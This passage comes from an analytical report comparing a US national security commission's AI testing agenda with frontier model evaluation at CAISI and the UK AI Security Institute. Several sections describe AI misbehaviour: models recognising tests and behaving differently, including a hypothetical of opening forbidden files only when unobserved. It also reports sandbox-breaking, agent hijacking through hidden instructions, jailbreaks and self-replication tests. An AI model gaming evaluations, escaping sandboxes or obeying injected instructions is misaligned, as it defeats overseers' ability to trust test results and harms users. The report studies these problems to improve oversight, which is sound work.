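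This was a sensible way to deal with slow clearances, because students would wait for them while earning their degrees. If every later cohort also had 500 students and nobody dropped out, the academy would eventually have 2,500 graduates working in government under the five-year obligation. But it could not have met the commission's deadline. Even if the academy had opened in the fall of 2021, half a year after the final report, its first students would have graduated in mid-2025 and started in junior jobs.

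No one can say how many of the academy's graduates would have become testers. An interagency board would have decided what expertise the government needed, so the academy would have trained testers only if agencies had asked for them. An agency that sees testing as a contractor's job would probably have asked for software developers instead.

Vice chair Robert Work told Federal News Network that the commission had received "extraordinary support" from Congress, and he warned against responding to its proposals with further study. GAO nevertheless studied the academy further, holding a roundtable in October 2021 of federal technology leaders, academics and nonprofit representatives on what such an academy should look like and what digital staff agencies needed. GAO's *Digital Services* presents the academy as a concept, and no such university appears to have opened since. The reserve corps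 also appears to have remained a proposal.

### Career fields and training

The commission also wanted the government to create new career fields. For civilians, it asked for new occupational series, the categories the government uses to classify its jobs, in software development, software engineering, knowledge management, data science and AI. The armed services would create career fields in software development, data science and AI, each with separate tracks for managers and specialists, so that good engineers could be promoted without becoming managers.

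Neither list includes testing. Data scientists can learn to test AI, since the work requires much of the same statistics. But people in a data science career field usually advance by building things, and may see two years of looking for faults in other people's models as a detour. The commission had called for an entirely new type of testing, so it should also have asked for a specialist track in it.

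NSCAI's training plans had a similar gap. In October 2020 the commission asked Congress for $10 million for an Air Force program that taught personnel to code and another $10 million for the Air Force's Digital University. It also wanted $5 million, rising to $6 million, for an Army program to educate senior leaders, technical staff and users of AI, and it supported a Naval Community College that would teach 40,000 people entirely online. By comparison, it later suggested $1.2 million a year for independent test centers.

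Some of this general training would have helped testing indirectly, because commanders who understood AI's potential and limitations could make better use of test reports. The Well News' *NSCAI Urges Creation of US Digital Service Academy, Digital Reserve Corps* reported that, according to Commissioner Mignon Clyburn, interviews with hundreds of officials had shown that leaders needed a better grasp of both.

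### The center that tests frontier models

Bodies that evaluate frontier models are a good test of the commission's diagnosis because they compete directly with AI companies for staff. The American one is CAISI, which had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by late October 2026. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, called it "tiny" and put its funding at $10 million a year. The Institute for Progress (IFP) put the center's operating budget at $15 million. The two figures may cover different years or kinds of spending.

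Both amounts are small. At the $300,000 per person that the commission allowed for standards staff in 2021, $10 million would pay for 33 people and $15 million for 50, with nothing left for computing. IFP estimated that the center would need at least $84 million a year to do all the AI readiness work that the White House's AI Action Plan assigned to it.

Britain already spends about that much. The Associated Press put the UK AI Security Institute's funding at about eight times CAISI's, or roughly $80 million. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put its workforce at roughly 100, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The institute itself reports more than 100 technical staff, plus people who work on policy, operations and strategy, so the newspaper's figure is probably too low for the whole organization. Its chief technology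 officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

The British case partly supports the commission. The AI Security Institute says a special structure within government lets it operate like a startup. Davies, a computer scientist at the institute who attended Harvard, chose it over a technology job in San Francisco. The commissioners had people like Davies in mind when they argued that the government could compete by offering important work. But the institute also has far more money than its American counterpart, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of its structure from that of its budget.

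CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired them within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The center still had no permanent leader in November. Other staff have left too.

The commission's diagnosis does not cover these problems. Faster hiring and better software help little when an office can afford only a few dozen people and its leaders keep changing. A Digital Corps would not have increased the center's budget, but it might have softened the effects by giving its members a career outside the center and a senior specialist to speak up for them.

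In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put the center into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A legal basis would make the center harder for a future administration to close, and might reassure applicants deciding whether to leave a secure job. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately, because an authorization only permits spending.

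Permanent government staff are not free of outside pressure either. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the administration might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since an office that depends on White House goodwill for its budget has reason to avoid embarrassing the White House.

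### Borrowed staff and outside testers

The commission recommended wider use of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets people from universities and certain other organizations work temporarily at a federal agency. An agency that cannot hire enough testers can use it to bring in a professor for two years to design evaluations. This is quicker than building a permanent staff, and the professor's career does not depend on the agency. That career may depend on AI companies, though, if they fund the professor's laboratory or hire its graduates. The agency also loses much of what the professor has learned when he or she returns to the university.

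Some government leaders told the commission that agencies should outsource all AI development because they could never hire or train enough experts. The commissioners disagreed, and noted in the January draft that they had not heard this argument from industry. They reasoned that an agency without its own experts eventually cannot tell whether it is buying the right thing. A contractor also has an incentive to fulfill the contract as written, even when the requirements are poor. If a contract requires a drone to be tested in calm water, the company has little to gain from pointing out that the drone will have to operate in strong currents, unless it expects the agency to pay for the extra tests.

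National laboratories and federally funded research centers have long-serving experts, but like any tester, they have a reason to be lenient if the agency whose system they examine also funds them. A laboratory may also have to judge AI that it helped a department develop.

AI companies and their suppliers can also do some of the work. In October 2026 Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It was the company's first benchmark from a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government might not have had the staff to write such a test itself. But a company that sells to developers has reason not to embarrass them, and could in principle sell them data that help their models do well on its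 test.

The government can guard against this without writing the whole benchmark. Suppose a company supplies 500 questions that test whether a model refuses to help with dangerous chemistry, and government chemists write another 100 of similar difficulty that they keep secret. If the model refuses 95 percent of the dangerous requests in the company's set but only 70 percent in the secret one, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The developer may have trained the model on the company's questions, or the company may have chosen requests that are easy to recognize. Either way, the agency would know not to rely on the 95 percent figure. It would need only a few chemists for this, but they would have to work for the government.

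## How far the agenda anticipated frontier model testing

A benchmark such as DualChem helps agencies judge what a model could contribute to chemical harm. The commission instead wanted tests to find out whether the AI that agencies planned to use would work as intended. It anticipated many of the methods that testers now apply to frontier models. But in its recommendations on threats and on testing, it did not ask the government to find out what harm people could do with a private company's model.

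### A customer's tests

In its January 2021 draft, NSCAI wrote that the government "must become a better customer and a better partner" for AI companies. The tests it recommended are ones a careful customer would run. For example, a navy buying mine-hunting software needs to know whether the software finds mines, so that it can refuse a product that misses too many. Frontier model testing also serves people who will never buy the model, such as the staff of a hospital if someone might use the model to attack the hospital's computers.

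| Question | Testing as the commission planned it | Frontier model testing |
|---|---|---|
| What do testers examine? | A system for a known mission | A general model with no fixed mission |
| Who built it? | An agency, or a company selling to one | A company that offers the model to many kinds of user |
| What do testers ask? | Does it work as intended? | What could it do, including things nobody intended? |
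| Whom do they answer to? | The agency that will use the system | The developer, a government or both |
| What access do they need? | The system, its data, its users and the place of use | The model, often without its safeguards, and sometimes its internal workings |
| What follows from a bad result? | The agency repairs, restricts or rejects the system | The developer delays the model, adds safeguards or limits who may use it |

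A good result in one kind of test can be a warning in the other. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own benchmark. Another Claude model, Opus 5.5, found 81.3 percent with its safeguards disabled. Mozilla uses Claude models to look for flaws in its Firefox browser, and a higher score is better for that work. For someone defending a network, the same score suggests how many vulnerabilities an attacker could find.

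Anthropic offers this model in two versions. The generally available one, Fable 5.2, has filters that block high-risk cybersecurity requests and most biology research, while most organizations that want the less restricted Mythos have to apply for it. The commission's tests instead help an agency decide whether to buy a system. Rejecting bad software solves the agency's problem, but if it rejected a model for being too good at breaking into computers, everybody else could still use it.

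Access to frontier models is also harder to arrange. An agency controls its own systems and can demand records from a contractor as a condition of sale. A frontier developer may have no such contract with the government, and has a strong reason to protect its model's parameters, since anyone who copied them would have the model.

### What a low error rate leaves open

A hypothetical example shows how much the two questions differ. An intelligence agency wants to use a general model to summarize reports. Its testers check 1,000 summaries and find a serious error in 20, a rate of 2 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the result) is about 1.3 to 3.1 percent. If the agency had set its limit at 4 percent, the model would pass.

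Another team wants to know whether the same model would help an untrained person do something dangerous. It recruits 80 novices and gives them a hard laboratory task, a harmless one that calls for the same skills as a dangerous one. Half of them may use the model. With it, 12 of 40 succeed, and without it, 6 of 40 do. The success rates are 30 and 15 percent, a difference of 15 percentage points. For success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with *n* people in each group, the usual approximate 95 percent interval for the difference is:

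(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*)

This gives 0.15 ± 0.18, or a range from −3 to +33 percentage points. The model may have doubled the novices' chance of success or made no difference.

The summary test cannot narrow that range. None of the 1,000 summaries required the model to guide anybody through a laboratory procedure, so the testers could have found the same 20 errors whether the model's help added nothing or 33 points. Checking another 10,000 summaries would measure the error rate very precisely but would not show how much the model helps novices. An accurate summarizer may be more likely to be a capable model in general, which is a reason to run the second study, but the summary test cannot replace that study.

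The commission's idea of justified confidence also applies to the second question. The study would not support a claim that the model raises novices' success rate by no more than 10 percentage points, because the interval reaches 33. It doesn't show that the model is dangerous either, because the interval includes zero. If the team had tested 100 people in each group and 15 in each had succeeded, the interval would have run from about −10 to +10, and the claim would have had some support. An assurance case can therefore cover a harmful ability as well as a useful one. But the commission asked agencies for assurance only about the systems they would use, so under its plans an agency could stop after the summary test.

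### Methods that carried over

The novice study closely resembles a test that the commission recommended. Like the trials of human-machine teams that Horvitz and colleagues wanted, it compares people who have the software with people who don't, but it uses novices instead of trained operators. The other difference is that a large improvement is now a bad outcome.

Red teaming also carried over to frontier model testing. The commission wanted teams that would push systems to "violate rules for appropriate behavior," as testers do when they try to get a model to answer a request it should refuse. But the commission's red team mostly plays an enemy who wants an agency's system to fail, for instance by making sonar software miss a mine, while a team testing a frontier model often plays a user who wants the model's help with something forbidden.

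NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, the summary of the final report's first chapter, took the commission's idea of sharing scarce red teams furthest. It suggested that the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence consider red-team communities serving the whole government. Such teams could have learned to test frontier models sooner than separate teams in each program, although the commission intended them to test the government's own AI.

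The rule that testers should repeat tests for every new class of task applies less well to general models. It is practical for mine-hunting software, which may go years without a new one. Users can give a general model a new kind of task every day, so testers who followed the rule literally would never finish. Monitoring a model in use works better because it covers the tasks people give it.

The working group had also read some of the research that frontier testing later drew on. Its footnotes repeatedly cite *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues about how AI developers can make claims that other people can check. The group used the paper mainly to support advice on testing, logs and audit trails for the government's systems, so the citations are weaker evidence of foresight than they may seem. In discussing failures not caused by an attacker,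 the group also cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. It compared a system with badly specified goals to the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods.

The recommendation in the practices that comes closest to a capability evaluation may be one about privacy. Horvitz and colleagues wanted agencies to measure how vulnerable a system is to attacks that extract private data, and they cited research on testing neural networks for accidentally memorized training data. A tester who tries to get a language model to reproduce someone's telephone number is looking for an ability that nobody wanted it to have. An agency that had extended this approach from private data to dangerous knowledge would have had an early form of frontier testing.

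### Threats without tests

The commissioners saw that AI could help attackers. The first chapter of their report lists faster cyberattacks and AI-enabled biotechnology among five threatening uses of AI that adversaries had already adopted or soon would. They noted that some learning programs could already find vulnerabilities, hide malware and attack selectively. They also warned that AI might enable someone to engineer a pathogen to be lethal or to target people with a particular genetic profile.

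NSCAI also expected these abilities to spread. In the draft, it predicted that many national security uses of AI would need only modest resources and "good, but not great, expertise," and that reckless use by criminals and terrorists was becoming more likely. This prediction leads naturally to the question of how much a particular model helps a novice. The draft's table of current applications includes language systems that can write computer code from a verbal description. But the table presents this as a richer way for people to interact with computers, and the chapter on threats attributes the danger of automated hacking to other kinds of program.

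The commission proposed defensive remedies, including AI-enabled protection for government networks, a joint center for planning cyber operations and an updated National Biodefense Strategy. It also proposed an AI assurance framework that agencies would use to work out how an enemy could attack their AI and how to defend it. Neither the summary of this chapter nor that of the chapter on testing includes a proposal for the government to test private companies' models before release. The independent test centers would have examined systems that agencies submitted.

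There was a reasonable argument for concentrating on defense. The commission was mainly concerned with China, Russia and other adversaries that could build their own tools, and with criminals using software that anyone could download. Testing an American company's model before release would not have stopped any of them. The draft also argued that most AI progress should remain with companies and universities, and that American technology firms, unlike Chinese ones, are not instruments of state power. Requiring companies to submit models to the government would have been hard to reconcile with that view.

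However, the government can learn from a test without the power to block anything. If it had found that a new language model helped novices write malicious software but gave them no help with biology, it could have spent more of its defensive budget on networks. The commission wanted sensors and realistic tests to improve cyber defenses, and measuring the tools available to attackers would have been a natural addition.

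### General AI and the meaning of "emergent"

The January draft listed more general AI as one of several research frontiers. Its paragraph headed "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence" said that AI had so far shown "narrow and deep competencies," whereas people carry skills from one task to another. It described a debate between researchers who expected specific breakthroughs toward humanlike abilities and others who thought AI would become more general gradually, one kind of skill at a time. The commissioners considered breakthroughs "decades away and in no way guaranteed" but thought the United States should work toward them because more general AI would have an enormous effect on the economy, society and security. The final report kept the heading and the remark about narrow competencies.

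The draft also mentioned the view that AI will become general gradually. If so, testers will have to deal with partly general systems long before anyone announces a breakthrough, so planning tests is more urgent than it would be if general AI were decades away. The draft described new training methods that would let systems handle tasks beyond their original scope. The final report nevertheless suggested labels naming a system's narrow task, which offer much less protection if the same software can also do many other tasks.

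Horvitz and colleagues came close to addressing this problem in a passage on privacy research, which mentions data that developers use to build "base models" that others later retrain for specific tasks. The passage is about whether people have consented to this use of their data. But if many agencies build on one base model, they also inherit its weaknesses and unwanted abilities, so it makes sense for somebody to test it once, thoroughly, before the agencies adapt it.

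The commission anticipated less of frontier model testing than the word "emergent" suggests. Horvitz and colleagues used it for behavior that arises when several systems interact. In frontier testing, the word often refers to new abilities within a single model. *Envisioning a Thriving Ecosystem for Testing & Evaluating Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) used it for dangerous capabilities that nobody had anticipated.

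The two meanings call for different tests. The working group's stress tests probe the points where one system hands over to another. An emergent ability in a single model might never show up in them, because it can exist without any handover failing. A tester has to look for it, for instance by asking the model to plan a burglary or find a flaw in code.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues warned that developers or outsiders may enhance a model after testing by building software around it that lets it act as an agent. For example, a model that can write a working exploit but can't run it could attack a computer if connected to a separate program that only runs code. The commission's advice to test the whole chain still applies well to this case, as does its call for research on how groups of AI systems interact.

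### What three safety groups asked for

The commission did hear from people who took general AI more seriously. *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies*, dated September 30, 2020, answered its request for public comments. It came from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank on extreme risks; the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research; and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, a research center at the University of California, Berkeley.

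On testing, they mainly asked the Pentagon to take account of tail risks, meaning unlikely but catastrophic failures. Their examples were a major escalation in a conflict and an event with mass casualties. The formula for failure-free trials shows why ordinary testing struggles with these risks. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 missions, there is about a 97 percent chance that it will not appear in 299 trials. That could be acceptable for a sonar drone that might get lost, but not for a system that might start a war.

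The groups also wanted the Pentagon to:

- allow faster test reviews only in specific and unusual circumstances
- let the Government Accountability Office, the Pentagon's inspector general or a similar body review its test processes from time to time
- reward people for red teaming and for reporting faults
- define each system's domain of use before developing it

The agenda called for government forecasts to focus particularly on the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence "in coming years or decades," because of its tremendous risk and uncertainty. It also warned against relying on predictions and said that new methods might remove the need for large sets of labeled data. The GPT-3 paper, published a few months earlier, had already suggested that this was possible.

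Some of this matches the commission's final report, but the overlap is poor evidence that the comment changed the commission's mind. The report recommends red teams, and its suggested labels resemble a defined domain of use. The commission had already included red teaming in its July 2020 practices, two months before the comment, and the three groups quoted those practices when they discussed combinations of AI systems. The groups took the idea of a defined domain from the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon.

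The commission moved less on the groups' more distinctive requests. In its summary of the chapter on testing, NSCAI said that the government must be able to fix critical flaws in time "to prevent inadvertent disasters," and called for oversight, audits and a review of high-risk systems. It did not set out special tests for catastrophic failures or name an outside body to review the Pentagon's testing. The draft that followed less than four months after the groups' comment put breakthroughs in general AI decades away, while the groups had allowed that they might be only years away.

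The groups pointed out that the commission's legal duties included considering "appropriate mechanisms for managing such technology," so it could have recommended government tests of private companies' models. But in the fall of 2020 the groups, three organizations with a special interest in extreme risks, did not propose such tests either. Their requests on testing concerned systems that the Pentagon would build, buy or use. It is therefore hard to fault a defense commission much for missing the idea. The low priority it gave to tail risks is a fairer criticism, because the groups had explained the problem clearly and tests for catastrophic failure would have been useful whoever built the system.

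### Four schools of testing

By early 2024 many people were testing frontier models, and they disagreed about what testing was. In a comment to NIST that February, Gruetzemacher and colleagues described four schools. They associated the TEVV school with NIST and similar measurement agencies, which want to certify that a system meets a standard. A second school builds benchmarks, shared sets of problems on which developers compare their models. A third conducts "evals," using red teaming and similar methods to look for dangerous abilities. The fourth draws on psychology to try to measure the underlying abilities that explain how well a model does on many tasks.

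Members of these schools would approach the report summarizer differently. A TEVV specialist would estimate its error rate on the agency's own reports. A benchmark builder would run several models on the same reports and rank them. A member of the evals school would recruit the novices. Only the psychological approach might connect the two results. If summarizing and laboratory guidance both depend on, for example, the ability to follow a long procedure, a good measure of that ability might help predict both, though someone would first have to show that it does.

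Gruetzemacher and colleagues judged the evals school to be closest to AI developers and furthest from traditional TEVV. Most of the commission's practices belong to TEVV, but it took its model for red teams from cybersecurity, where the comment also traces the evals school's methods. The largest difference is in what testers look for, which affects how each group understands the other. A TEVV specialist may expect an "evaluation" to follow a fixed procedure and give the same result when repeated, while a red team may use the word for a week of creative attacks. The comment urged NIST to set up a group to define the key terms.

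It also raised a problem with testing only the version of a model that the public will use. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the research that Gruetzemacher and colleagues cited suggests that this training can leave the underlying abilities in place. A small amount of further training can make them available again. Horvitz and colleagues had worried that an agency might accidentally make a system worse by retraining it. A frontier tester also has to consider that an outsider might retrain a model to make it more dangerous. Testers therefore need to measure what a model can do without its refusals, as well as whether it refuses.

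That takes deep access. The comment proposed providing it at a national center for AI safety and testing, where developers would place their models on a computer cluster with no outside connection, starting with 256 to 512 specialized chips. Researchers would work in the building, and their results would leave it only on paper. The government could also test its own intelligence and defense systems there. The center would have served both purposes in the table, though testers would have needed separate studies for each.

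### A model that suspects a test

The commission's methods assume that a system behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, which was a safe assumption for most AI at the time. Horvitz and colleagues warned that test data might not represent real use, but testers can correct that by collecting better data. Frontier models present a further difficulty because they may detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

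In November 2026, Pogorelec reported less sandbox-breaking behavior from Mythos 5.2. A sandbox is a closed environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. The model may be better behaved, or it may have believed it was being tested, in which case it might act differently in real use.

Anthropic has used tools that read a model's internal states to look for signs that it recognizes tests, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. Of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, 43 percent scored 6 or more, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. The post credits Anthropic with acknowledging that such awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety, but criticizes the company for saying little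 about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

A hypothetical example shows how far such an effect could mislead testers. Suppose a model opens files without permission in 10 percent of the tasks it treats as real and in none of those it treats as tests. If it treats 80 percent of test tasks as tests, then in 1,000 test tasks it treats 200 as real and opens forbidden files in about 20. The testers measure a rate of 2 percent, with the same interval as for the summarizer, 1.3 to 3.1 percent. In service, the model treats only 5 percent of tasks as tests, so the true rate is 9.5 percent. Running ten times as many test tasks would narrow the interval around 2 percent but would not bring the estimate closer to the true rate.

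Testers could learn more by giving the model each task in two forms, one with obvious signs of a test, such as invented company names, and one that closely copies real records. If the model behaved worse in the realistic form, they would know the ordinary test results were too favorable. This works only while testers can still make tasks that the model mistakes for real work. When they can't, reading the model's internal states may help, but an outside tester would need the developer's permission.

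The commission's advice to keep monitoring a system in service also helps here, though the commissioners gave it for other reasons. If the agency found from logs of the first 1,000 real tasks that the model had opened forbidden files in 95 of them, it would know that its test result of 2 percent had been wrong, but it would also have 95 incidents to deal with.

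## What the US AI institutes took from the commission

When the US government first tested a frontier model before its release, in 2024, the commission had been closed for about three years. Several of its members still worked on AI policy, and the new testing body, the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), was part of NIST, where the commission had wanted to put much of the civilian work. The evidence suggests that the commission had some influence on AISI, but not that AISI grew out of it. One former commissioner's organization helped draft the executive order that set AISI's early agenda, senators borrowed one of the commission's budget figures, and NIST acknowledged the commission's recommendations. AISI took most of its methods from AI companies, independent evaluators and the British government.

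### What the commissioners did next

Jason Matheny has the best-documented link to the 2023 order. He served on the commission, worked on technology and national security in the White House from 2021, and left in 2022 to run RAND, a research organization that advises the government. In Senate testimony in April 2023, he proposed using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry, to make companies report large AI training runs and the resulting models.

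Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, used the same law for the same purpose. Companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations had to tell the government about them and report the results of red-team tests. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft the order, and a RAND spokesperson confirmed it.

This is good evidence of Matheny's influence but poor evidence of the commission's. The commission had concentrated on AI that agencies would use, whereas this requirement covered private companies' models, whoever used them. Matheny made the proposal a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, when many people with no connection to the commission were worried about the same thing. Serving on the commission may have given Matheny contacts and credibility, but the idea came later.

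Eric Schmidt and Yll Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, founded the Special Competitive Studies Project in October 2021 to continue its work. The project's published recommendations on AI and national competitiveness kept the commission's ideas in circulation. Schmidt also attended Senator Chuck Schumer's closed forum on AI in September 2023. Neither man appears to have had a documented role in drafting the order or designing AISI.

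Eric Horvitz, who led the writing of the commission's test practices, joined the president's council of science advisers in 2021, where he could advise the White House. His employer, Microsoft, was one of seven companies that promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models before release, and it later joined AISI's consortium of more than 200 organizations. Horvitz could have had influence through the council and the consortium, but his and Microsoft's membership doesn't show that AISI adopted anything because of him.

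### Citations and a budget figure

Executive Order 14110 does not mention the commission, but this is weak evidence about the commission's influence because presidents seldom cite reports in their orders. The order's instructions to NIST are more informative. NIST was to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities that could cause harm, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity. An official working from the commission's report would more likely have asked for ways to check that agencies' own systems worked.

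NIST did refer to the commission in 2021, when it began work on its voluntary risk framework and described the project as consistent with the commission's recommendations. Congress had already ordered the framework, so NIST was acknowledging the recommendations rather than giving them as the reason for the work.

The clearest borrowing from the commission is a spending target. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of four senators led by Schumer published an AI policy roadmap, in which they urged Congress to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defense as soon as possible, the level proposed in the commission's final report. The commission had wanted non-defense spending on AI research to double every year until it reached that amount in fiscal 2026.

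AISI received about $10 million a year, or 1/3,200 of the senators' $32 billion target, though that target covered research of all kinds and only a small part of it would have paid for testing. AISI's budget was well above the $1.2 million a year the commission had requested for independent test centers. But the commission had also requested $25 million a year for AI testbeds at NIST, and the two requests together come to more than twice AISI's budget. Congress's shortfall was moderate for testing, where the commission's requests were modest, and much larger for research.

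### A stronger rival

AI companies had begun testing models for dangerous abilities before AISI existed. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts probe GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself to other computers. That September, Anthropic published a policy under which its safeguards would depend on the results of such tests.

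In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models. The taskforce recruited researchers from companies and universities to evaluate the most capable systems. It became the UK AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same week that the US Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute.

These groups have direct links to AISI. In April 2024 AISI appointed Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, as its head of AI safety. It signed a partnership with the British institute the same month, and the two ran AISI's first published tests together. Those tests covered subjects that companies and outside evaluators had already been working on, such as whether a model could help with a cyberattack or dangerous biology.

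Red teaming appears in both traditions, so AISI's use of it does not show which one it drew on. The commission had taken red teaming from cybersecurity, and AI companies could do the same without reading its report. The two traditions differ over the search for unintended abilities, where AISI clearly followed the companies and the British.

The commission probably influenced the political setting for the institutes more than their methods. It had spent two years telling Congress and the agencies that testing AI was a national security matter and that NIST should play a large part in it. Officials who wanted to create a testing institute in 2023 did not have to argue either point from scratch. This influence is plausible but hard to prove, because NIST would have been an obvious home for the institute anyway.

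### How testing worked in 2024

AISI had no power to demand a model from anyone, so it relied on agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer.

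AISI and its British counterpart still published results on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 in December. They tested both models' biological and cyber abilities and their skill at developing software and AI. They also tested whether Claude's safeguards held up against attempts to get around them.

NIST's own staff could not do all of this well. Someone who knows how to measure error rates may not know which laboratory step most often defeats a novice trying to grow a dangerous virus, and the people who do know may work in places where such knowledge is secret. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 24, 2024 therefore divided the work:

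- The Commerce Department, through AISI, would be the government's main contact for AI companies. It would run voluntary tests before and after release, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and the ability of models to act autonomously.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, would run classified tests of whether models could help with offensive cyber operations.
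- The Department of Energy, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, would test for nuclear and radiological risks.

In November 2024 the Commerce Department set up the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), chaired by AISI, to bring these specialists together. Its members came from the Pentagon, the Energy Department and its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. A chemist at a national laboratory could write questions for a model while AISI dealt with the model's developer and ran the tests.

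TRAINS is the part of the 2024 arrangement that most resembles one of the commission's proposals, the shared red teams, though the commission meant those teams to attack the government's own AI. The resemblance does not show that the planners of TRAINS had read the commission's report, since anyone short of experts might have thought of sharing them.

### A new name and a new mission

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, but he did not close AISI. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made national security and American competitiveness its top priorities. The Congressional Research Service sees a broader shift in these years from making AI safe, for instance by aligning it with human values, to making it secure against threats such as cyberattacks.

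The center remained industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to study Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of them. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center's tasks included comparing American systems with those of adversaries, tracking how widely people use foreign AI, and checking it for security flaws and foreign influence.

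This mission is closer to the commission's outlook than AISI's was. The commissioners saw most of their subjects as a competition with China, and a public comparison of American and Chinese models would have suited them. But the commission had proposed testing to learn whether AI was good enough to rely on. A center tasked partly with showing who is ahead has a reason to prefer flattering results, so the quality of its published work deserves a close look.

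### DeepSeek and the first evaluations

CAISI's first large evaluation, published on September 30, 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

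CAISI's security tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. In a simulated environment, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those based on American frontier models to follow the malicious instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

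CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. An agency choosing software to read its incoming mail would want to know both results, so the commission would have recognized this as the kind of test it had in mind.

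The evaluation also measured how often models repeated inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, and DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. Lutnick cited the results to declare that "American AI dominates." The measurements can be sound even if he had an interest in them, but no comparable test measured how often models repeated misleading American narratives.

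In November 2025 the center evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American ones. Its scores varied widely by subject. It solved 40 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, compared with 73.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5. On one mathematics competition it scored 93.1 percent, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8.

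Kimi K2 Thinking's answers also varied by language. It agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only about 7 percent in English, so a tester who used only English would have missed most of the censorship. For much the same reason, Horvitz and colleagues had asked testers to report results separately for different conditions.

### Measuring an eight-month gap

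The center's method had improved by May 2026, when NIST published the *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Testers ran nine benchmarks covering cyber tasks, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They committed to the benchmarks beforehand, so they could not pick the ones that made the model look bad. They also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to make sure a poor score did not come from running the model incorrectly.

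Combining nine benchmarks into one figure takes some care, because 80 percent on an easy test may show less ability than 40 percent on a hard one. The center borrowed a method from research on school exams, in which the models are the students. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the chance that the model solves the task is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The testers estimated abilities and difficulties together from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On their ability scale, every 200 additional points roughly triples the odds of solving a task.

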